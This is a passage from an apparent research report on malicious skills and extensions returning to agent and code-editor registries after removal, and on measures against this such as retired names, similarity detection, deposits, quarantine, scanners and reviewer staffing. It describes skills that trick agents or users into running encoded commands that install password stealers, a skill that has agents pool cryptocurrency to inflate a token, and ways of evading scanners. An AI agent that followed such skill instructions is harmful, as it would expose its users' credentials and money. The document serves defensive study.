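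More than 300 of the original skills had used this sequence of prerequisite, text-sharing page and encoded command. ClawHub's audit still passed one of the new skills and had no verdict on the other until mid-May. The server and the final malware were new, so a blocklist of known addresses and files would have missed them. Unit 42 treats this as the same campaign continuing on new infrastructure. It might equally be the work of an imitator, because several security companies had published the method in detail by then.

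A third skill, omnicogg, used the old server and the original malware. Its publisher hid the malware by adding 22 megabytes of filler, making the file larger than many scanners will process. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly described the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. This was a failure to remove a known package rather than a return, though ClawHub users would not have noticed the difference.

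The remaining two skills were new kinds of fraud. One steered users towards financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Five skills in more than three months is few compared with the hundreds in February, but Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so a rate can't be calculated.

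### Copies that other people keep

A removed skill can also return without any effort from its author. OpenClaw kept a public copy of ClawHub's contents on GitHub, and OpenSourceMalware found that deleting a skill from the registry did not delete it from the copy. People who cloned the copy received the malware too. OpenSourceMalware raised this with the OpenClaw team several times in February, without success.

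Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found four such skills in an unrelated GitHub project. Their names, including coding-agent-1gx and google-qx4, follow the ClawHavoc pattern. The project's owner may have copied them from the archive without knowing what they were. If a registry indexes GitHub projects, as Skills.sh does, copies like these could appear in its search results under the name of someone with a clean record. Tencent reports that malicious skills have spread from ClawHub to Skills.sh, but gives no count and doesn't identify who moved them.

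Banning the original publisher does nothing about such copies. Checking the history of the person who lists a copy would not help either, because that person may be honest.

### The same pattern in code editor extensions

Registries of code editor extensions have the clearest examples of a publisher returning under a new account. Koi (2025) tracked a publisher it calls TigerJack, who had at least 11 extensions on Microsoft's marketplace under three account names: ab-498, 498 and 498-00. The two most popular, C++ Playground and HTTP Format, had more than 17,000 downloads between them. Both worked as advertised, but one also sent the user's source code to TigerJack's server and the other mined cryptocurrency on the user's machine. Three other extensions checked the server every 20 minutes for new code to run.

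Microsoft removed TigerJack's two popular extensions. On 17 September 2025, TigerJack published five extensions at once from the 498-00 account. One of them, cppplayground, contained the code of the original C++ Playground. Koi does not give the date of the first removal, so the time between removal and relisting is unknown.

TigerJack made no effort to hide its return, perhaps because it didn't need to. The new account's name was almost the same as the old one's, and most of the extensions had the same names as before. Microsoft's marketplace automatically rejects publisher names that resemble popular ones, but a similar check against banned publishers would have been more useful here.

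Some of TigerJack's extensions had no malicious code when they first appeared. Koi thinks they were meant to collect installs and good reviews before a harmful update. Microsoft removed them too, because they came from the same accounts as the malicious ones. This is a benefit of judging publishers as well as packages, but Koi notes that this would have missed the harmless extensions if TigerJack had uploaded them from an unconnected account. The two original extensions stayed available on Open VSX, so TigerJack didn't have to list them there again.

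The second example is unfinished ransomware. In March 2025, ReversingLabs, a software security company, found two malicious extensions, ahban.shiba and ahban.cychelloworld. Both encrypted files in a test folder and demanded one unit of a cryptocurrency, without giving an address to send it to. In June the company found ahbanC.shiba, which did the same. The part of the name before the dot identifies the publisher, so the extension name was unchanged and the publisher name had gained one letter.

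According to Microsoft's documentation, extension names must be unique, so ReversingLabs tested why the name "shiba" had been available. Its researchers published a harmless extension and then tried to publish another with the same name. The marketplace refused while the first was online, and also after they had "unpublished" it, which hides an extension but keeps its statistics. Once they removed it completely, anybody could take the name. They also published a harmless extension called Solidity-Ethereum, a name that earlier malware had used. In 2023, ReversingLabs had found that the names of deleted PyPI packages could be reused as well, though according to PyPI's documentation, it can block names previously used by malicious packages.

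The timing is not entirely clear. The old extensions received their last update in early March, and ahbanC.shiba appeared on 24 March. ReversingLabs believes the marketplace completely removed the originals only a few weeks after the copy appeared, which doesn't fit its own finding that a name becomes free after removal. The copy stayed online for about twelve weeks, until somebody unpublished it around 17 June.

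GlassWorm's operators stole Open VSX logins and returned to the registry in repeated waves, moving from new accounts to compromised accounts that belonged to real developers. Unlike whitewashing, in which an attacker escapes a bad record, this gives the attacker a developer's good record. Tencent reports that GlassWorm also spread between different editors, so banning it from one registry would not have contained it.

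### npm and PyPI

Registries for ordinary software have faced copied malware for much longer. A 2024 study found that groups of near-identical malicious packages averaged 137 packages on PyPI and 18 on npm, so attackers there evidently reuse their work on a large scale. But the size of a group alone doesn't show whether one publisher uploaded everything within a few days, as hightower6eu did, or somebody uploaded a new copy each time moderators removed the last one.

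The Paperclip attacker, for example, returned to PyPI with a second malicious package a week after the first. Defenders reported the second one within an hour. An attacker who returns to a registry that finds malware this quickly probably does little harm, so the speed of detection matters at least as much as the number of returns.

Tea token farmers were still flooding npm with packages in November 2025, about 19 months after Sonatype reported on their packages. Since these packages stole nothing, this is better evidence that removal fails to discourage spammers than that malware returns.

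### Would the publisher's history have helped?

The table lists the cases that the reports describe in enough detail. Each time ends when the package was uploaded again or when someone noticed its return, whichever date the source gives, so some of the real delays may be shorter.

| Case | Time to return | What changed | Could publisher history have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake ClawHub tool, February 2026 | Same day | Skill name | Only if the account was the same |
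| thiagoruss0 and stveenli, February 2026 | Under a week | Accounts, skill names, where the malicious command was hidden | No, but the server was the same |
| TradingView skills, May 2026 | About three and a half months after Koi's report | Skill names, server, final malware | Probably not, if it was a new account |
| TigerJack, September 2025 | Unknown | Publisher name, from 498 to 498-00 | No, but the names were nearly identical |
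| "shiba", March 2025 | Three weeks or less after the last update | One letter of the publisher name | No, but the names were nearly identical |
| GlassWorm on Open VSX | Repeated waves | Fresh accounts, then stolen ones | No, since a stolen account has a good record |
| Paperclip attacker on PyPI, July 2026 | Seven days | Package | Only if the account was the same |

In most of these cases the new account's own record would have been blank or good. Treating every blank record as suspicious would have affected TigerJack's new account and the "shiba" publisher, along with every honest new publisher. It would not have stopped the attackers who used stolen accounts.

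The useful clues all connected an old identity to a new one. In three cases, a registry could have seen the connection without knowing who the publisher was. Similar publisher names linked the old and new identities of TigerJack and "shiba", and a shared server linked those of thiagoruss0. OpenSourceMalware found another link by looking at GitHub activity. The account zaycv had starred projects by aslaep123, and zaycv's skills downloaded files from aslaep123's repositories.

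Tencent used names and timing to connect accounts that it does not accuse of spreading malware. Three publishers, bytesagain, bytesagain1 and bytesagain3, had 551 skills between them and posted at alternating times. Each alone looked like an ordinary busy author, but Tencent concluded that they were probably one production line.

Attackers can easily remove these clues. They can choose an unrelated name, and the TradingView skills already used a new server. Between February and May, the attackers kept the same trick, a fake prerequisite that leads to a command. A scanner could look for this trick, but many legitimate skills also have prerequisites, and the February version that used a fake website put the command where a scan of the skill's files could not find it.

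### Return rates that nobody has measured

No published study gives the share of removed malicious extensions that come back, on ClawHub or on any other agent registry. Several related numbers are missing too:

- the share of banned publishers who open another account, and how long they take;
- the share of returns that come from the original publisher, from an imitator, or from somebody who copied the files without knowing what they were;
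- the share of removed packages that turn up on a different registry;
- the share of attempted returns that scanners stop before anyone can install the package.

OpenClaw could answer part of the last question from its own records, since its rules forbid publishers from switching accounts to evade bans and its scanners hold back new uploads. It has published the rules but no figures on how often publishers break them.

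The cases above can't fill the gap because they cover only attackers who managed to return, and researchers have no reason to write about one who gave up. Researchers also notice a return only when it resembles the original. Someone who came back with a new name, a new server and a rewritten skill would appear in the reports as a new attacker, so the number of known returns is a minimum.

Even with complete data on uploads, the return rate would depend on how many separate parties ran the accounts. If one group ran all twelve accounts on Antiy's list and then came back as thiagoruss0, the rate would be 100%. If twelve separate criminals had rented the same malware and only one had come back, the rate would be 8%. Antiy says that the relationships between the attackers need further analysis.

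Counting the packages that return, instead of the people, would avoid this problem. A researcher could store the files of every removed skill, compare each new upload with them for a year, and record how long each copy took to appear and how long it stayed listed. OpenClaw's archive would have made this easy for outsiders, but it went offline in the summer of 2026. OpenClaw, or anyone who saved a copy of the archive, could still run such a study.

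Such a study would find copies with small changes but miss those that an attacker had rewritten, which takes little effort. Antiy suspects that a language model wrote the 500 to 700 lines of documentation that came with the original ClawHavoc skills, and the same model could write a different version for each upload. The measured rate would therefore be too low, and it would probably become less accurate as attackers learned what the comparison could detect.

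## Tests of measures that make returning harder

A removed package can come back under its old name, under a respected project's name, from a new account or as a rewritten copy. Registries have measures against each route, but most of the evidence about them comes from cases where a registry introduced a measure and attackers then worked around it, not from controlled tests.

### Retired names

When PyPI's administrators delete a malicious project, they often forbid anyone to use its name again, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). The list of forbidden names is private. When a user called Fridolín asked for it on Python's discussion forum, one person replied that there were no plans to publish it and estimated that about 90% of the names were spam. The thread also includes a warning against treating every blocked name as malicious.

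Retiring a name protects people whose build scripts or skill instructions may still refer to a package long after its removal, when whoever holds the name controls what gets installed. It does little against a publisher who is willing to use a new name. Retiring names would have stopped the second "shiba" extension and most of TigerJack's extensions, but the attackers who returned to ClawHub in 2026 all used new names.

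Microsoft has since closed the gap that let anybody reuse the name "shiba". The Next Web's *Bloom Security’s Extension Resurrection research exposes a blind spot in developer security* reports that in October 2025 Microsoft began protecting the names of extensions that administrators remove, and that in June 2026 it did the same for extensions that their own authors remove. The second change matters because an attacker gains more from the old name of an honest package than from the old name of malware. PyPI still had the same weakness in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *'Revival Hijack' on PyPI Disguises Malware With Legitimate File Names*.

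Bloom Security, which did the 2026 research, looked at extension packs, which install several editor extensions at once. It found that 677 of 4,179 packs on Microsoft's marketplace and 94 of 321 on Open VSX referred to at least one extension that did not exist there. An attacker who published an extension under a missing name would have reached everyone who had installed the pack, even years earlier, because packs update automatically by default. Open VSX at first refused to let Bloom publish one of the missing extensions, because the registry's index still held a reference to the name. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Bloom got past this by raising the version number. Open VSX now rejects packs that refer to missing extensions and has assigned the namespaces at risk to its own account.

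Blocking a name can also harm the publisher who was impersonated. After Open VSX removed the 77 counterfeit extensions in August 2026, the publishers of the real React Hooks Snippets, OPM Flow Editor Support and RumbleDB JSONiq found their products' names on its malware list. Open VSX released the names after they proved ownership, but Gooding notes that the registry has published no general policy for such cases. Companies whose blocklists record only names must then choose between blocking the real extension and losing the record that some machines may have installed the counterfeit. Gooding recommends recording the exact version, file hash, publisher and source repository along with the name.

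### Proof that a publisher owns a name

ClawHub reserves each namespace for its owner. When two parties claim the same one, OpenClaw's rules allow staff to transfer the name, reserve it, hide the existing listing, add a redirect, ask for more proof or decline. Staff weigh existing use and the effect on users, so a rightful owner who claims a name late may not get it.

Reserving a respected project's namespace stops a returning publisher from using it, but not from registering a similar one. The attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills owned the GitHub organisation getpaperclipai and would have passed any test of ownership. Requiring publishers to prove they control a web domain has the same limit. Before Microsoft required six months of good standing, ReversingLabs pointed out that a publisher could buy any domain and receive the marketplace's blue check mark.

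Open VSX offers some evidence that impersonation is hard to screen out. Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* announced that new extensions would go through checks before publication, including one for clear cases of name and namespace impersonation. The foundation planned to monitor the results without blocking anything in February 2026 and begin enforcement in March. The 77 counterfeits, with copied names and namespaces, appeared in late July. Either enforcement was delayed or the check did not cover names that their owners had registered only on Microsoft's marketplace.

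Ownership checks can also block honest publishers. According to the documentation on the Model Context Protocol site, nobody can publish to the official registry for tool servers under an organisation's name after an ordinary GitHub login, because GitHub returns an empty list of the user's organisations. Publishers can instead use GitHub's build system or a personal access token, but tokens can be stolen, which is how the GlassWorm attackers took over accounts on Open VSX.

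### Comparing uploads with removed packages

A registry that keeps the files of removed packages can compare every new upload with them, whoever the publisher is. Comparing hashes takes the least computation but finds only exact copies. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hashing misses among 137,470 skills from the SkillsMP registry. Exact hashing found 20,016 redundant entries, about a quarter of the 81,427 that the paper's own tool, SkillReuse, found.

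SkillReuse splits each SKILL.md file into its header, its prose and its code. It measures how alike two skills are in each part and as a whole, then combines the results into a probability that the two are copies. The split helps because people often change one part and leave the rest. In one real pair, an author took a security-testing skill with 26 blocks of code, moved all the code into separate files and kept the header almost unchanged, so a tool that compared only code would have found nothing in common.

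Zhu and colleagues tested the tool on 300 pairs of skills. In half of the pairs, one skill was a copy of the other. Some copies came from projects that developers had openly copied on GitHub. The researchers made the others by altering real skills, sometimes with a language model. The table shows the share of copies that each method found. MinHash compares overlapping strings of five characters, and the word-frequency method gives more weight to rare words.

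| Kind of copy | Pairs | MinHash | Word frequency | SkillReuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relabelled | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Partly edited | 50 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Rewritten for the same purpose | 57 | 19% | 67% | 81% |

On a larger set of 450 pairs, SkillReuse found about 75% of the rewritten copies. Detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker, because nobody in the test was trying to evade the tool. A publisher whose upload fails can rewrite it and try again. The tool also reads only SKILL.md, and the Paperclip attacker had put the malicious command in a different file.

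The more serious problem is that most copies are not malicious. Two thirds of the skills had at least one close copy, 95% of the copied pairs had different authors, and a skill had about 15 copies on average. Zhu and colleagues also found 22 skills in their collection that installed the password stealer from the ClawHavoc campaign. These came from three accounts, and one skill appeared under two accounts with the same malicious command. The closest matches to the 22 skills had similarity scores between 0.94 and 0.96 out of 1, but only three of those matches also contained the malicious command. The others shared the legitimate text that the attackers had built on.

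A registry that automatically rejected every skill resembling a removed one would therefore punish the author of the original and everyone else who had reused it. Zhu and colleagues suggest using similarity to decide which skills to inspect. The inspector can then look for the part that did the harm, such as a command or a server address. But that part is easy to replace. The TradingView skills returned with a new server and new malware.

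### Identity checks and deposits

Retiring names and comparing files don't stop a publisher from returning with a new account and a new package. Registries have tried to make accounts harder to open, mostly through the email address. In June 2025, somebody opened one PyPI account with two-factor login fully set up, 46 more within three hours two days later, and another 207 within four hours on 24 June. According to Cyber Security News' *PyPI Bans Inbox.ru Domains Following Massive 1,500+ Fake Project Uploads*, the accounts uploaded 1,525 fake projects, 740 of them on 30 June. Two-factor login makes an account harder to steal, but it doesn't show that two accounts belong to different people.

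PyPI responded by blocking all addresses from Inbox.ru, the email provider the attackers had used, which also shut out honest developers. A similar restriction had affected people with Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which are much more common. PyPI now checks the reputation of each email address, rejects disposable ones, and has let Outlook and Hotmail users back in. This is better for ordinary users, but an attacker can still buy or steal addresses with a normal history.

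The closest thing to a direct test of preventing re-listing came when PyPI temporarily suspended all new account registrations. Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks* describes an attacker whose program opened a fake account, published the malware again under a new name and then updated the attacker's GitHub projects to use it. The program last registered successfully about six hours before the suspension. After that, the attacker gave up on PyPI and put the malware's web address directly into the code. The suspension stopped the re-listings immediately, but the malware stayed available elsewhere, and honest newcomers could not register while the suspension lasted.

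A registry could reserve stronger checks for publishers who want more than a basic listing. GitHub requires anyone who sells paid plans for an app on its marketplace to provide a contact, use two-factor login and verify a domain. The app must also belong to an organisation, so a developer with a personal account has to set one up first. A plugin registry could similarly require stronger checks for skills that handle passwords, and let anyone publish a skill that formats text.

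The support discussed here for deposits and lasting pseudonyms comes from theory, including Makridis's model, and from simulated markets. If PyPI had required a $20 deposit per account, the operators of the PyPI campaign would have put up about $5,000 for their 254 accounts and lost all of it when PyPI removed the projects. But the same deposit would hardly deter a thief who needs only one account to publish one password-stealing skill.

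Like any entry fee, a deposit would burden poorer developers most. Paying by card also reveals the publisher's identity to the registry or its payment company, which would be a problem for anyone publishing a censorship-evasion tool anonymously. A scheme that accepted either a deposit or a once-only credential would exclude fewer people, but it would also let an attacker choose whichever was cheaper.

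### Delayed visibility

ClawHub hides each new release until its automated checks finish. A registry could hide newcomers' releases for longer, to give people time to find malware before it spreads. PyPI (2025) dealt with 66% of the year's malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24, which gives an idea of how long that would take. But those times start from the report, so they leave out the time it takes someone to examine the package and report it. Outside security companies find much of the malware on PyPI, and they couldn't examine a completely hidden release, because only the registry's own scanners would have access to it. Listing the package openly and delaying only its installation would avoid this problem.

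A delay after the first upload does not affect publishers who add the malicious part later, as the Paperclip attacker did. SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new ‘sleeper’ extensions on Open VSX* describes 73 harmless-looking extensions that attackers had planted on the registry, six of which later delivered malware. To catch these, the registry would have to delay updates too. That would slow honest publishers fixing a security hole, and attackers would claim any exception made for urgent fixes.

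PyPI administrators can quarantine a project when it is reported, rather than when it is uploaded. Nobody can install or change the project while they decide whether to release or delete it. They quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and released one, whose owner had broken a rule against disguised code and then fixed the violation. The rate of visible mistakes was low, but nobody independent checked the deleted projects.

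Quarantine is easy to reverse, so PyPI considered starting it automatically after enough credible reports. Its example rule required two reports from approved security researchers, or one from a researcher and one from an ordinary user. Under that rule, a hundred fake accounts could not hide a project without a researcher's report, whereas four were enough on ClawHub in May 2026. The rule makes limited use of reputation, rating the person reporting instead of the publisher. Its weakness is that honest reports from ordinary users alone would not trigger quarantine either.

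### Removing copies from users' machines

Removing a listing leaves installed copies working unless the registry's operator also controls the program that runs them and can uninstall them remotely, as Microsoft can with VS Code. Microsoft's forced uninstalls stop malware that would have kept collecting data for months, and a returning publisher has to persuade every victim to install its extension again. The uninstalls don't prevent publishers from returning or recover passwords that an extension has already sent.

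Microsoft has not published how many machines its uninstalls reached or how quickly, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It reports that engineers review extensions flagged by its later scans before removing them. In the first months of 2025, 26 of the 136 extensions Microsoft reviewed, about one in five, stayed online. Automatic uninstalls without this review could have deleted legitimate extensions from many machines.

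Registries sometimes act on much weaker evidence. After Koi reported a weakness in Open VSX's publishing process in May 2025, the operators deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory*. Deactivating the extensions was reasonable, but forcibly uninstalling all 81 would have been harder to justify. A registry that can do both needs a higher standard of proof for forced uninstalls.

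Uninstalling would be less complete for skills than for VS Code extensions. OpenClaw records where it got each skill, so it could find the copies it had installed, but it would miss a copy that a developer had pasted into a project folder or that another agent was using.

### What ClawHub's scanners catch

All the measures that inspect contents depend on a person or program recognising malware. *After the Party* compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed in June 2026: one based on a language model, one that searches files for fixed patterns, and VirusTotal. All three had a usable result for 61,990 of the 65,175 listings. They disagreed about whether to flag 23,702 of those skills (38%), and all three flagged only 446.

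Because the scanners disagreed, two annotators read 180 skills to check which was right, without seeing the scanners' results. They judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers weighted the sample to represent a pool of 276 skills. In the table, sensitivity is the share of skills flagged by the annotators that the scanner also flagged. Precision is the share of skills flagged by the scanner that the annotators also flagged, and specificity is the share of skills not flagged by the annotators that the scanner also didn't flag.

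| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Fixed patterns | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

Using all three scanners together would help only a little. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. All three scanners left 154 of the skills unflagged, and the annotators' judgements imply that about 37 of those deserved a flag. Together the scanners therefore caught about 70 of the 107, or 65%, compared with 61% for the language model alone.

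These rates do not describe the whole registry, mainly because of how the researchers chose the pool. They needed the exact files that the scanners had seen, and their only archive dated from 20 March, so a skill qualified only if its latest version in June matched the archived one, file for file. This excluded everything published or updated after 20 March, which is most of the registry, and left less than half a percent of the listings. It also excluded anything removed before June, so malware that ClawHub had already caught and deleted does not count in the scanners' favour.

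Precision would differ even if the scanners behaved identically on newer skills, because it depends on the share of skills that should be flagged. That share was about 39% in the pool. If it were only 5% in the registry, about 15% of the flags from a scanner with the language model's sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

The annotators were also looking for more than malware. They could flag a careless skill that mishandles private data, so a sensitivity of 61% does not mean that the scanner misses 39% of malicious skills. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for malicious intent. They read every file of 140 randomly chosen skills that their own scanner had rated benign and found no missed threat. With a sample of that size, the true rate of missed threats among skills rated benign could still be as high as about 2%.

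*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more careful scanner. The tool lists the sensitive operations in a skill's instructions, settings and code, such as reading a file or sending data, then uses fixed rules and a language model to trace whether data from one operation reaches another. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and manual review confirmed that 400 of the 620 were malicious. The platforms had not yet confirmed these when the paper appeared. The 400 are a minimum, because nobody reviewed the skills that the tool did not flag.

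In the same study, a test set poorly predicted the number of false alarms in real registries. On 200 selected skills, the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the seven registries, but it raised 220 at most. Test sets usually include benign skills that look suspicious, and such skills are rarer in a real registry.

### How many reviewers a registry would need

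ClawHub grew by about 349 listings a day between 20 March and 22 June 2026. Reviewing each one by hand for 15 minutes would take about 87 hours a day. That would require 11 reviewers working eight hours every day, or about 15 working five days a week. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and a skill with several linked files could easily need more.

The reviewing load also changes quickly. Skills created in March and still listed in June averaged about 846 a day, which would have needed 26 reviewers. Between 22 June and 14 July the registry grew by about 133 a day, which would have needed four. With only four reviewers in March, the registry would have fallen behind by more than 700 skills a day. These counts leave out updates, although 41% of the listings in June had more than one version.

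According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI had a similar number of new projects in 2025, about 356 a day, and one full-time safety employee helped by volunteers. It managed because it did not try to inspect everything, and outside researchers searched for malware at their own expense. PyPI handled somewhat more than 2,000 malware reports that year, which would take about 500 hours at 15 minutes each.

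A registry can also use reputation to choose what to inspect. For example, reviewers could read every new listing from publishers without a record and a random 10% of those from established publishers. How much work this saves depends on how many listings come from established publishers, which is uncertain. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 6,309 listings came from 2,392 publishers, and the median publisher had only one. The sample overstates the share of beginners, because it may include only one of a publisher's ten skills. The table shows two possibilities, both for 349 listings a day.

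| What reviewers read | Skills a day | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 349 | 87 | 10.9 |
| Every skill that at least one ClawHub scanner flags | 136 | 34 | 4.2 |
| All newcomers and 10% of the rest, if 40% are established | 223 | 56 | 7.0 |
| All newcomers and 10% of the rest, if 70% are established | 129 | 32 | 4.0 |

Reading only the skills that Wang and colleagues' tool would flag would be far less work still, at one or two a day, but reviewers would never see what the tool misses. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, make the same objection to SkillSieve, a scanner that uses a quick first check to decide which skills to read more closely. In their test, SkillSieve raised false alarms on only 0.6% of acceptable skills but found just 55% of the bad ones. Their own scanner, which does not depend on a first check, found 96% of the bad skills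 and raised false alarms on 4.2% of acceptable ones.

Using reputation to choose which uploads to review helps against whitewashing, because a banned publisher who opens a new account goes back to having every upload read. Honest beginners face the same scrutiny, but if the registry has enough reviewers, they face only a short wait, which is milder than being hidden or charged a fee.

The same rule makes an established account more valuable to an attacker. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of the malicious skills they read. A newcomer would get 0.25 malicious skills through on average before being caught. An established account, with one upload in ten inspected, has an 8% chance of being caught each time and would get 11.5 through. If each success earned 30, as in the earlier example of a ban's cost, the established record would be worth about 340 to the attacker, far more than the 15 assumed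 there for a second-hand account. The true gain would be smaller because users and security companies would also report the malware.

Raising the random sample from 10% to 25% cuts the established account's expected successes from 11.5 to 4. If 70% of listings come from established publishers, the larger sample requires 5.2 reviewers instead of 4.0. The attacker would still have an advantage over a newcomer, and honest publishers would lose some of the benefit of their long records.

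A registry can also read every skill that asks for something dangerous, whoever publishes it. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 13% of listings showed signs of access to passwords or keys. Adding all of those to the 70% case would take 4.9 reviewers. A good record would then no longer help a skill that openly reads passwords, but the registry would still miss the ClawHavoc method, in which the skill tells the user or the agent to install a separate program. To cover that method, the registry would have to read every skill that runs shell commands, about half of the sample, which would take 7.5 reviewers.
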